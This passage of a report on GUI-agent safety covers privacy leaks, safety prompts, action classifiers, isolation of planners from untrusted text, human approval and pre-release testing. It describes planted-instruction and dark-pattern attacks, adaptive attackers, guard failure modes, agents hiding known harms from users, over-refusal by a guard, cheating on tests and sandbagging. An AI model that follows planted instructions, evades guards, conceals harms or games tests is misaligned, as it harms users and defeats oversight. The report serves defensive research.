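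After the booking, copies of Ana's data may remain in the screenshots, the logged trajectory and the agent's notes. Chen and colleagues warn that GUI agents may keep interaction logs or send data to cloud models, where outsiders could access it. Zhang and colleagues interviewed 15 people who used such agents, and many couldn't say what the agents collected or shared. Some speculated, without evidence, that companies trained on their data.

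Memory can also spread private details during a task. Roh and colleagues found that GPT-4o carried facts such as marital status and health conditions in its notes for five to ten steps, while o3 kept only the immediate goal. If an agent keeps such notes after the task ends, Ana's divorce could appear in a later booking. *MaskClaw* (2026) describes MemPrivacy, which finds private details on the user's device and replaces them with labelled placeholders in the agent's memory.

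A retention limit removes data that the agent no longer needs. For Ana's booking, the scaffold could discard each screenshot once the model has chosen an action, keep a short list of actions so that she can check what happened, and clear the notes when the clinic confirms. However, this makes mistakes harder to investigate, because nobody can look at a deleted screenshot to find out why the agent typed the wrong number. Deleting the phone's copies also doesn't delete the copies held by the model's provider. CAPED has this limitation too, since it can't control what a provider does with the data the task requires.

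Developers want to train on user trajectories because these show real inboxes and medical forms, which they avoid when collecting examples themselves. Developers need a user's consent before training, because deleting a screenshot later wouldn't remove what a model had already learned from it.

*GUIGuard-Bench* handles its data with unusual care. It published 121 of its 241 trajectories after replacing account names, phone numbers and ID numbers, substituting AI-generated images for private chats where necessary, and checking the results by hand. It withheld the other 120, which it uses with consent and deletes if that consent is withdrawn. Anyone testing a model on the withheld set must agree not to keep the data or train on it. A company with millions of users could adopt the same consent and deletion rules, but it could hardly check every screenshot by hand.

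*Scaling GUI Agents with Visual State Transitions* (2026) describes a training method that needs less personal data. The model learns from changes between one screen and the next, without the user's request, which may contain private details. The screenshots can still show private content, so they need the same careful handling.

### The position paper's proposals for prompts

Chen and colleagues proposed giving prompt-based agents explicit instructions to protect data, limit its retention, and get the user's consent before accessing sensitive information. Researchers have tested explicit instructions more directly than other safeguards, with mixed results.

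In *AgentDAM*, a system prompt that explained what counts as sensitive and gave worked examples cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 36.2% to 8.5%. Its task completion rate fell from 45.5% to 41.5%, and the other agents also completed fewer tasks. Much of the privacy gain came from Reddit posts, where the number of tasks with a leak by at least one agent fell from 89 to 18. That number fell only from 73 to 55 on the other 150 tasks, including a drop from 22 to 16 on contact forms, which most resemble Ana's booking.

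Goel and Gurevych tried three prompts on three models. All three prompts reduced the average share of attempted runs that leaked private data, from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%. One prompt told the agent to name the recipient and state what would be appropriate to share with them before writing anything. With that prompt, the share of outputs containing everything required also rose, from 63.2% to 86.3%.

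Roh and colleagues tried a vaguer prompt that told GPT-4o to be careful not to use irrelevant information. In a test with 13 fictional users, disclosures rose from 58.9 to 86.0 per 100 actions. The researchers suspect that the warning drew the model's attention to the details it was supposed to ignore. The studies used different models and tasks, so wording may not be the only reason their results differ. Still, an instruction to think about the recipient has better support than a general warning.

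PrivWeb, which pauses an agent before it uses highly sensitive data, is the closest test of consent, but its results are preliminary because it had only 14 users. Chen and colleagues also want agents to retrieve a site's privacy policy and explain it when asking for consent. Such an agent would have to resist commands hidden in the policy, like those in the fine-print attacks of 2025.

The scaffold or the provider is a better place than the prompt to enforce limited retention, because only they can delete a log. An instruction in the prompt can still discourage the model from copying Ana's diagnosis into its notes.

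### The position paper's proposals for training

For trained agents, Chen and colleagues proposed pretraining on privacy-focused data, fine-tuning to prevent leaks, and reinforcement learning that rewards protective behaviour and penalises unauthorised disclosure. The evidence for these measures is less direct than for prompts.

Goel and Gurevych designed their scenarios for testing, but the format suggests how a developer could train an agent on contextual integrity. Each scenario contains the state of the user's apps, a request, a recipient, and lists of what to share and what to withhold. Let u be 1 if the agent shares everything required and 0 otherwise, and let ℓ be 1 if it shares anything forbidden and 0 otherwise. A simple reward, in the same multiplied form that Kang and colleagues used, would be

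r = u × (1 − ℓ)

The agent would earn the reward only if its message was both complete and discreet, so it would earn nothing by refusing the task to protect privacy.

The developer would also need to vary the recipient while keeping the data the same. Ana's antidepressant prescription may belong on a clinic form that asks about current medication, but not in a message to her manager. An agent trained on both cases couldn't succeed by memorising a list of private data.

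*PrivacyFlow* cites existing work that applies reinforcement learning to contextual integrity in language models. Goel and Gurevych cite a paper by Goel and colleagues reporting that harmless fine-tuning can break contextual privacy in language models. Hahm and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary agent tasks similarly made models less likely to refuse requests. A developer who trains a model that already protects private data to operate screens should therefore include privacy examples in that training and test for leaks again afterwards.

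Models differ widely on identical scenarios, which suggests that how companies build them affects their discretion. The gap doesn't show whether pretraining data, fine-tuning or rewards made the difference. Pretraining is the least practical of the three for many developers to change, because it is already done when they start from an existing open model.

Training might also reduce how much masking disrupts an agent's planning. When black boxes or replacement text hid part of the screen, the specialised open models in *GUIGuard-Bench* changed their plans much more than the general commercial models did. The researchers suggest that privacy-aware training could make such models more robust. A developer could try this by masking some of the training screenshots, so that the agent learns to book Ana's appointment without seeing the rest of her calendar.

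## How far can prompts, filters, isolation and human approval make up for missing training?

A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't retrain it, but it can add safety instructions to the system prompt, have a classifier check each action, keep untrusted text away from the part of the agent that makes decisions, or ask a person to approve important steps. If it controls how the model's output begins, it can also add a response prefix, a method that restored refusals in some fine-tuned agents.

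### Safety instructions in the system prompt

An instruction is the easiest of these guardrails to add, but its effect depends heavily on the model. On 50 especially hard OS-BLIND tasks, Ding and colleagues told agents to identify and refuse harmful actions. The share of tasks in which an agent did harm in at least one of three runs fell from 98% to 84% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 96% to 90% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. As noted earlier, the same prompt halved Claude 4.5 Opus's rate but did not lower EvoCUA-8B's.

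These results suggest that an instruction mostly brings out caution that a model already has. In Cui and colleagues' tests with forged system messages, a short safety instruction greatly reduced successful attacks, even against general-purpose open models such as Qwen3-VL-32B. Instructions seem to help least with open models specialised for operating screens, which also have the least safety training. However, Ding and colleagues' prompt test included only two such models and used only tasks that Opus had failed every time.

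Instructions have worked better against planted commands. In *RedTeamCUA* (2025), researchers told agents to look for malicious instructions in web content and to follow only instructions that matched the user's goal. On 50 high-risk examples, this cut successful attacks by nearly half, but about 50% of attacks still succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a version of Operator without its confirmation checks. *INFUSE* (2026) covers 19 newer models and 41,824 attack attempts on agents in general. Stronger instructions were the most effective single defence in its tests, but their effect on the agents' usefulness varied by model.

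Dark patterns are harder to warn against, because they often contain no command for the agent to disobey. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tests agents on 700 web tasks that each contain a dark pattern, such as a pre-selected premium delivery option. The patterns worked on most agents in about 70% of tasks, and on people in 31%. Warnings in the system prompt reduced their effect by only 12% on average, and a second model acting as a guard reduced it by 28.6%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

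*DECEPTICON* also supports the suspicion that agents in the earlier dark-pattern study avoided some manipulation by luck. All six of those agents resisted appeals to popularity on a single website. Cuvin and colleagues found that such appeals worked 60% to 94% of the time, depending on the agent, across the 110 generated tasks that used them.

An instruction to watch for harm may also do little for an agent that already recognises the harm but goes ahead anyway. *SEAM* (2026) describes tasks in which the agent had to pass through the page that revealed the harm. Agents running on a DeepSeek model opened that page every time, yet they confirmed the harmful action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the information appeared. *SEAM* concludes that these agents recognise the harm but don't reliably act on that recognition. A guardrail that can block the action doesn't rely on the agent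 to stop itself.

### Classifiers that check each action

A classifier reads the user's request, the current screen and the agent's proposed action, then allows or blocks the action before the scaffold carries it out. The developer can update the classifier without changing the agent.

Judging single actions correctly doesn't guarantee that an agent will carry out tasks more safely. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) asked several models to label 324 proposed desktop actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, labeling 79.9% correctly. It got every action from ordinary tasks right, but only half of the 58 actions from tasks with an added hazard. In one of these hazardous tasks, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and a careless agent would also delete the history of other sites.

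They then used Gemini to guard an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 through 45 tasks of this kind. Without the guard, the agent finished 28 safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent again finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and the guard halted the other two. One of the halted tasks had succeeded without the guard. The gain was probably small because the guard had trouble with the same situations as the agent.

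Classifiers may also work poorly outside the tests their developers designed. DeAction, another guard for computer-use agents, scored 84% on its creators' benchmark but 58% on OSGuard, where it caught 21% of unsafe actions. *INFUSE* reports that safety classifiers designed for chat transferred poorly to attacks hidden in an agent's environment.

Some classifiers miss certain harms because of how they are designed. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) describes a guard that checks each click separately. According to the paper, the guard misses harmful typed text, series of clicks that are each safe but cause harm together, and inputs crafted to fool the classifier. It would therefore miss a passport number typed into an optional box.

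### What a classifier needs to remember

The same tap can be a theft or an ordinary payment, depending on what the user authorised. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) trained a guard for phone agents that keeps a running record of that authorisation. In their example, the user asks the agent to send money to a contact. The agent finds the contact's number at the second step, selects someone else at the sixth and confirms the transfer at the ninth. A guard that stores only the last few screens cannot detect that the recipient is wrong.

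The researchers used 35 pairs of identical actions to test how much this record helps. The user had authorised only one action in each pair. The guard handled both actions correctly in 22 pairs with the full record, but in only seven without the part that tracks authorisation.

MobileGrail also separates deciding whether an action is unsafe from deciding when to block the agent, two decisions that earlier guards had merged. It labels an action unsafe only if that action would itself violate the user's authorisation, but it may block the agent a few steps earlier, once the agent's behaviour no longer fits the request. A guard that labels every early sign of risk as unsafe learns to flag harmless steps such as opening an app.

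The researchers compared guards on 210 recordings that end in a violation. Each had a harmless counterpart in which the agent performs the same operations with the user's permission.

| Guard | Violations blocked | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 7.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 87.2% | 8.1% |
| MobileGrail (2 billion parameters) | 76.2% | 15.7% |
| The same small model without this training | 64.5% | 75.7% |
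| OS-Sentinel, an earlier guard running on Kimi-K2.6 | 39.3% | 57.1% |

Gemini may have had an advantage, because it also produced the examples that MobileGrail learned from. OS-Sentinel was at a disadvantage, because it is designed to react to early signs of risk. Even so, the small model's improvement shows that a guard needs its own safety training, although using one means the developer doesn't have to retrain the agent.

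Gemini and Kimi ran in the cloud, so using either as a guard would send every screen to a company's servers, including screens that show messages, payments or medical records. MobileGrail can run on a phone, where its fastest version took a median of 4.7 seconds per action. Developers may therefore have to choose between a more accurate guard and a more private one.

False alarms matter because most tasks are harmless. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 tasks contain a violation. At the rates in the table, MobileGrail would stop seven or eight violations and interrupt about 155 harmless tasks. Gemini would stop nine or ten and interrupt about 75. The real number of interruptions would probably be lower, because the harmless tasks in this test all involve sensitive operations such as payments, and many everyday tasks don't.

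A false alarm does less harm if the agent can recover from it. MobileGrail gives the agent a reason for each block, and the agent then tries another way. In a live test on 110 phone tasks, this reduced fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 and increased completed tasks from 48 to 58. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, because an attack that MobileGrail interrupts midway counts as partly successful.

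MirrorGuard, the model that rewrites an agent's unsafe thoughts, shows why false refusals need independent testing. Its developers had found few of them. When Ding and colleagues ran it on the 50 hard OS-BLIND tasks, it cut EvoCUA-8B's failure rate from 100% to 24%, far more than the safety prompt had. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary desktop tasks, so much of its apparent protection on that agent may have come from refusing too often.

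### Isolating the planner from untrusted text

Prompts and classifiers lower the chance that a planted instruction works, but an attacker can keep trying new wordings. Isolation instead keeps the instruction away from the model that decides what to do. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, October 2026) describes an isolation system called SA-CUA.

Suppose a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds an answer in a forum. SA-CUA works as follows:

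1. A classifier checks whether the request is specific enough to verify later. It sends "follow the instructions on screen" back to the user, because a stranger could have written those instructions.
2. For each type of page, a language model proposes rules for which regions are under the site operator's sole control. It sees the page's structure with the text removed, so an attacker's words can't influence the proposal. A later check against the real text can remove rules but not add any.
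3. During the task, software masks the whole screen and then uncovers the trusted regions. The planning model sees the forum's menus and buttons but not its posts.
4. When the planner needs information from a masked region, it asks a second model, which sees the full screen but can't click or type. The answer has to be of a fixed type, such as a date, a web address or a package name. The planner receives a placeholder for it and can't read the value.
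5. An independent check decides whether the value may cross over. A component that hasn't seen the value works out what to expect from trusted sources, such as the user's request, the planner's own knowledge or the user's contact book. Ordinary code then compares the two, and the planner can read the value only if they match.
6. A policy blocks clicks and typing in untrusted regions. Scrolling is always allowed.

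Step 5 is necessary because a malicious package also has a valid package name, so restricting the type of answer would not keep it out. Asking another language model whether the name looks right would not be safe either, because the name could contain text written to persuade that model. Under SA-CUA's check, an attacker can make the comparison fail but can't get a value of their choice accepted.

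Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL-CUA, an earlier design whose planner writes the whole plan in advance without seeing the screen. The table gives the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. An attack counts as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

| Test | Unprotected | CaMeL-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions (65 tasks): attacks succeeded | 46.2% | 0% | 0% |
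| Planted instructions: tasks completed | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| Swapped values (78 tasks): attacks succeeded | 43.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Swapped values: tasks completed | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
| Ordinary desktop tasks (36): completed | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| Ordinary website tasks (99): completed | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

The 86.2% completion rate comes from one planning model on one benchmark, adapted from *RedTeamCUA*. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the planner, SA-CUA completed 81.5% of the same tasks, again with no successful attacks. Its completion rate fell much more on the ordinary tasks, to about half the unprotected agent's, because some of them require acting on information the system can't verify.

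Masking also hides a lot of harmless content. On 160 hand-labelled screens, rules written by the better of two models hid all 6,467 untrusted items that could contain free text, but also 62% of the trusted items. Successful tasks took 7.5 times as many tokens (the units of text and image that a model processes) as they did with an unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many when the system could reuse earlier processing.

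SA-CUA's protection works only if the user is honest and lists trusted websites and email contacts, nobody has hacked those sites, and the rules that uncover trusted regions are correct. The system also accepts GitHub as a reference for checking values, although anyone can publish there, because many software tasks would otherwise be impossible.

These assumptions leave out two of the problems that matter most for privacy. SA-CUA treats whatever a site's operator puts on the page as trusted, so it would show the planner a pre-ticked insurance box as part of the legitimate interface. It also does not guarantee confidentiality, so even without an attacker, the planner could type the user's passport number into an optional field on a trusted booking site or publish private information in a forum post.

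The best models may need isolation less, at least against attacks like these. Seip and colleagues ran ten hard examples through Anthropic's computer-use service with its normal safety classifiers on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two attacks, both times sending a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Ten examples are too few to rule out attacks that would work on Opus 5. SA-CUA's design, by contrast, gives a reason to expect protection against wordings nobody has tried.

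### What people miss

The remaining guardrail is to ask the user. In the fine-print study, Chen and colleagues had 39 people do the same web tasks as the agents, on the same altered pages, and explicitly asked them to avoid privacy violations. Even so, 38 (97.4%) accepted malicious privacy policies, and 35 went on to enter sensitive data that the task didn't need.

The participants did the tasks themselves, so the study didn't test how well people supervise agents, although the paper presents the result as evidence of overtrust in agents. They also used an invented person's details and had nothing of their own to lose. Still, the result undermines the idea that a user would spot a bad policy if the agent passed it on for approval. It's unclear whether people handle deceptive defaults better than agents, because the paper gives two figures for how often participants fell for the pre-selected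 membership: 35.9% in the text and 76.9% in a table.

Tang and colleagues came closer to testing supervision in the second phase of their dark-pattern study. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. They could pause a recording, let it play on to approve what the agent was doing, or skip it to object, but they couldn't take over.

According to the paper's text, participants were less likely to fall for dark patterns in 14 of the 16 tasks when supervising. Its table shows avoidance rising for ten patterns, staying the same for four and falling for two, so the count of 14 seems to include the four unchanged results. Each figure is based on only about 11 people, and one of the two declines, from 100% to 90.9%, came from a single person.

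The study compares supervised Operator with people working alone, so some of the improvement may be due to Operator. In the first phase, without a supervisor, it had avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five show best what people add:

| Dark pattern | Avoided by people alone | Avoided by people supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
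| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Unnecessary registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

On average, supervisors avoided the manipulation in these tasks only about 54% of the time. The outcome may therefore still be bad even when an agent recognises a critical point and hands the decision to a supervisor.

The interviews suggest why people miss dark patterns when supervising an agent. Several participants considered only the item the agent had selected, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. Eight said they had to switch between the agent's written plan and its actions on the page, and often missed actions as a result. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants were also more likely to report noticing no dark pattern when supervising (66%) than when working alone (59%).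 They avoided some harm by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, but this left the booking unmade.

Expertise and confidence aren't reliable protection either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of deception through agents, reports that only 24% of users noticed the initial security disclaimer. In two coding scenarios, IT professionals detected 0% and 9.1% of attacks, slightly fewer than general users. The researchers think the professionals checked the quality of the agent's output but trusted its process.

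### Approval fatigue and better confirmations

After many harmless requests, users approve the next one without reading it or switch the requests off, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports involving agents with access to files. Failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, in some cases because the user had turned on a mode that allows everything, avoiding hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the request didn't give the user enough information to decide. Incident reports can't show how often approvals work, because nobody files a report when a user catches a mistake.

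Better classifiers would help here too. If MobileGrail asked the user about every block in the earlier example of 1,000 tasks, the user would face about 20 false alarms for each real violation, and might well approve the real one out of habit. Letting the agent try another way first, and having it ask only at critical points, keeps questions rare enough for users to take them seriously. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked, for example before placing an order.

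The wording of an approval request also matters. Many of the uninformative requests in the incident reports showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For instance, an agent might ask permission to run a setup script without explaining what the script will do. The equivalent for a GUI agent is asking "Click Reserve?" without explaining what the click will do.

Tang and colleagues recommend that a confirmation include what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which suspicious features it found. They also suggest highlighting these on the page so that users don't have to follow a separate panel. For the Lisbon booking, a useful request might read: "Pay €280 for two nights, non-refundable? I removed the pre-selected travel insurance and left the optional passport number blank." Tang and colleagues didn't test whether this kind of confirmation helps people catch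 more manipulation.

If the agent overlooked the insurance, the confirmation it writes won't mention it. Agents may also keep quiet about problems they have noticed. In the runs that *SEAM* analyses, agents carried out the harmful action and told the user about the harm less than 2% of the time. The scaffold is a safer source for the basic facts because it can read the price, the ticked boxes and the contents of each field directly from the page and list them for the user.

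### Which gaps close without retraining

Guardrails work best when the developer can write the rule in advance. Software can hold every payment until the user approves it, even if the model never learned to pause. It can also keep an agent off unfamiliar websites, which would have prevented the disclosure on the fraudulent discount page unless the user had added that page to the trusted list. Against planted instructions, SA-CUA's design is the strongest option for tasks that don't depend on strangers' text. A developer who needs the agent to read reviews or sellers' descriptions and act on them has to accept some risk, use a model with better training, or involve the user.

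Filters only partly protect against harmful requests from users. A company that hosts an agent can block many of these requests with a classifier, but someone who downloads the model can remove the classifier.

Careless disclosure on a legitimate site is much harder to prevent with safeguards outside the agent. Isolation doesn't stop it, a click checker can't detect it, and people asked to approve the agent's actions often miss it. Goel and Gurevych found that prompting the agent to consider the recipient reduces leaks, and masking can keep some data from the agent. But once the agent legitimately holds a passport number, a person or system has to judge whether a particular form should receive it. A guard could do this, but it would need the privacy training that the agent lacks.

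## How should an agent be tested before release?

Even after adding training, guardrails or both, a developer needs to test how the finished agent behaves. The tests should use the scaffold and default settings that will be released, because the same model can leak more data in one scaffold than in another. They should cover ordinary tasks, harmful requests, manipulated screens, and legitimate tasks in which the agent could easily disclose too much.

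### One booking, four tests

The Lisbon hotel booking can supply an example of each:

- Ordinary task: the agent books the room on an honest site and asks before paying.
- Harmful request: the user tells the agent to pay with a stolen card.
- Manipulated screen: the site has selected travel insurance in advance, or a listing contains text telling the agent to send the guest's details elsewhere.
- Tempting disclosure: the user asks the agent to tell the hotel about a late arrival, and the calendar shows that the reason is a hospital appointment.

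Developers learn more from risky tasks when they also test harmless counterparts. *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents this way. In one pair of tasks, the user asks the agent to share an image over Bluetooth, and the image is harmless on one phone but shows credit card details on the other. The benchmark has 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk everyday tasks, sorted using people's ratings of possible harm, and 50 more tasks with planted instructions.

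A good agent completes low-risk tasks, and refuses high-risk ones or asks for consent first. An agent that refuses high-risk tasks but also fails low-risk ones may be incapable rather than careful. The agent running on Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, nearly fit this pattern. It often refused high-risk tasks but completed fewer low-risk tasks than any other agent. GPT-5 had the best balance of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier.

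### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead alone |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion rate | Share of tasks the agent finishes | Includes tasks it finishes after a leak or a manipulation |
| Refusal rate | Share of harmful requests it declines | An agent that refuses everything scores 100% |
| Over-refusal rate | Share of harmless tasks it declines or needlessly interrupts | An agent that never refuses scores a perfect 0% |
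| Attack success rate | Share of attacks in which it does what the attacker wants | An agent that can't operate the page looks safe |
| Leak rate | Share of tasks in which it discloses data the task doesn't need | An agent that gives up before the form looks discreet |
| Protected completion rate | Share of tasks it finishes without a leak or a manipulation | Treats a harmful result and a harmless failure alike |

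Suppose an agent attempts 100 bookings on manipulated sites. It completes 85, but in 25 of those it buys unwanted insurance or gives away a passport number. Its task completion rate is 85%, and its protected completion rate is (85 − 25) / 100 = 60%.

A more cautious agent that completes 60 of 100 bookings and never falls for a manipulation also has a protected completion rate of 60%. It harms nobody but leaves 40 people to book their own rooms, whereas the hastier agent leaves only 15 people without a room but harms 25. Developers should therefore also report the number of harmful runs, including those in which the agent didn't finish the task.

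Even the completion rate can be wrong. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents can use their tools to cheat on tests. It advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating, close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules clearly in the prompt. Scoring can also penalize careful agents, as WebTailBench's first verifier did by marking them down for stopping.

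A developer should run each task several times, because an agent can behave differently when it repeats the same task under identical conditions. Researchers at Princeton point out in *NIST benchmark reliability* that accuracy doesn't capture this inconsistency. The developer should report both the average and the share of tasks with at least one harmful run. If an agent leaks a passport number in one run out of five, its average looks tolerable, but many regular users will eventually encounter the leak.

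### When the agent refuses

Suppose an agent receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 40 immediately and another 30 after it has begun, but in 10 of those 30 it has already done something harmful, such as sending the first of several abusive messages. A test that checks only the first step would give a refusal rate of 40%. A test that counts refusals at any point would give 70%, although the agent refused before doing harm on only 60 requests.

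The test has to record when each refusal happened and what the agent had done by then, because developers can't estimate later refusals from early ones. The commercial models in Sun and colleagues' phone study sometimes refused partway through a task, while the Claude models in OS-BLIND rarely did. The test should also separate refusals from tasks in which the agent got stuck, because a more capable successor might complete those tasks.

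*MobileSafetyBench* reports a single refusal rate that counts asking for the user's consent as a refusal. This rightly credits an agent that asks before sharing a card number. But a developer also needs separate figures for refusing and asking, since a user can approve a harmful action by mistake.

Tests for over-refusal need the same detail. For the Lisbon booking, the agent should stop once, before payment. If it also asks about the cookie banner and the choice of dates, it still finishes the task but interrupts the user twice for no reason. Test designers have to mark where a pause is appropriate, and a simulated user has to answer the agent's questions so that asking doesn't end the task. The guardrails should be on during these tests because they can also cause needless refusals, as MirrorGuard did.

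### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Resistance to manipulated screens is the hardest part of the plan to test well, because real attackers can change their approach when it fails. A fixed set of attacks shows only whether an agent resists those attacks, and developers may already have trained their agents against them.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* demonstrated this on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which operated software through tools rather than a screen. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tested them on another, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

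*SIR* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with newer models that operate a computer through its screen. It used 50 cases from the RedTeamCUA benchmark in which an agent, while doing a harmless task for its user, reads a forum where a stranger has planted a comment. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful action and finished the user's task. A program checked both by inspecting the computer afterwards.

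The researchers compared the benchmark's fixed attack with an automated attacker that had up to ten attempts at each case. One version of the attacker learned nothing from its failures, while the other could analyse them and apply the lessons in later attempts.

| Agent | Fixed attack | Up to ten attempts, without feedback | Up to ten attempts, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16% | 34% | 54% |
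| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 10% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 28% |

A developer who ran only the fixed attack would have concluded that Gemini 3.5 Flash was nearly immune, but an attacker given feedback succeeded in 14 of the 50 cases. The researchers did not turn on Google's opt-in detection of planted instructions, which might have lowered the rate.

Adaptation explains only part of the gap between the fixed and adaptive attacks. The adaptive attacker also had more attempts, and an agent may fall for the same text on one run and ignore it on the next. When CAISI repeated five of its attacks 25 times each without changing them, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because both allow ten attempts. Between those columns, feedback added 14 percentage points for Opus 4.8 and 20 for Gemini.

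With 50 cases per model, these rates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 37% for Opus 4.8 and from about 18% to 42% for Gemini, so the study doesn't show which of the two is safer. The fixed attack never succeeded against Gemini, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The attacker also had more information than most strangers would, because it could see the agent's screens and actions after each failure, along with any reasoning the model returned. But some of what it learned from attacking Opus 4.6 also worked on the other two models without further feedback. An attacker could therefore practise on one agent before attacking another, although this added only two to five cases out of 50.

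Most companies that release agents can afford adaptive testing. Xiong and colleagues estimate that one round of 50 cases costs about $250 for Opus 4.8 and $25 for Gemini, plus at most $10 for analysing the failures. Ten full rounds would cost about $2,600 for Opus 4.8, but the actual cost would be lower because the attacker stops working on a case once an attack succeeds.

One overall attack success rate also doesn't show how much damage each attack does. CAISI's five attacks ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing and deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI recommends reporting the success rate for each task, because file theft that rarely succeeds can matter more than a harmless email that is often sent.

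### How many tests are enough?

A low attack success rate can still mean a high risk for someone who uses an agent often. If each hostile encounter succeeds with probability p, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one success in n encounters is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 1% success rate and 100 encounters, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Independence is a strong assumption because an agent that ignores a planted comment once will probably ignore the same comment again. Repeating one attack therefore adds less risk than the formula implies. On the ART benchmark, a single attempt against Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 45%. The formula is more realistic when the encounters involve unrelated attacks. Developers can avoid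 relying on it by measuring repeated attempts directly.

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%. For 300 tests:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

An agent that passes all 300 tests could still fail about 1% of the time. At that rate, a user whose agent faces 100 independent attacks has a 63% chance of being harmed at least once.

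If an agent passes all n tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3 / n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. These have to be different tests, because ten versions of one fake login page may all exploit the same weakness. Counting them as ten independent results makes the agent's safety look more certain than it is. AI 800-3, a report on this kind of uncertainty from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, applied generalised linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This statistical method can account for related test items, and in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

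### Agents that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may be more careful than usual, or may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging.

Kili Technology's *What Meta's Muse Spark Report Reveals About LLM Benchmarks* cites Meta's April 2026 safety report, in which the model Muse Spark flagged public benchmarks as likely evaluations 19.8% of the time and internal ones 2.0% of the time. One possible reason is that public benchmarks had appeared in its training data. The figures don't measure whether Muse Spark behaved differently when it suspected a test, and they come from language-model benchmarks rather than GUI tasks. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, has a commercial interest in persuading companies to commission private tests.

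GUI tests may be especially easy for an agent to recognise as tests. A mock shop with six products, an inbox with nine messages or a user called Jane Doe looks artificial. Developers can make the test environment more realistic, keep some tests private, and search the agent's written reasoning for signs that it is treating the task as a test.

Testers can also report results separately for runs in which the agent mentions a possible test and runs in which it doesn't. Suppose an agent faces 100 manipulated pages and mentions a possible test on 20 of them. If it resists all 20 of those attacks but falls for eight of the other 80, the attacks succeed 8% of the time overall but 10% of the time when the agent voices no suspicion. Even 10% may be too low, because an agent can suspect a test without mentioning it. But the pages that arouse suspicion may also contain clumsier attacks, which the agent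 would have resisted anyway.

Keeping test data secret helps prevent models from scoring well by memorising benchmarks. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has started a programme that evaluates models on data they can't have seen. It will begin with large models that interpret images, the kind most GUI agents run on. A good result wouldn't establish that an agent built on such a model is safe, since safety also depends on the agent's scaffold and permissions.

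### Outside testers and official guidance

Developers tend to test for the problems they expect, and they have an interest in good results. An outside team can try different attacks and use a different definition of failure. Yet Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for most of the agents in their index.

An outside evaluation is most useful if the testers can use the finished product, repeat attacks without being blocked, and see the agent's trajectories. They should also run some tests the developer hasn't seen and be free to publish their results. Otherwise the developer could train the agent on the tests or release only the favourable findings.

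US agencies have begun to recommend such testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use the new term.

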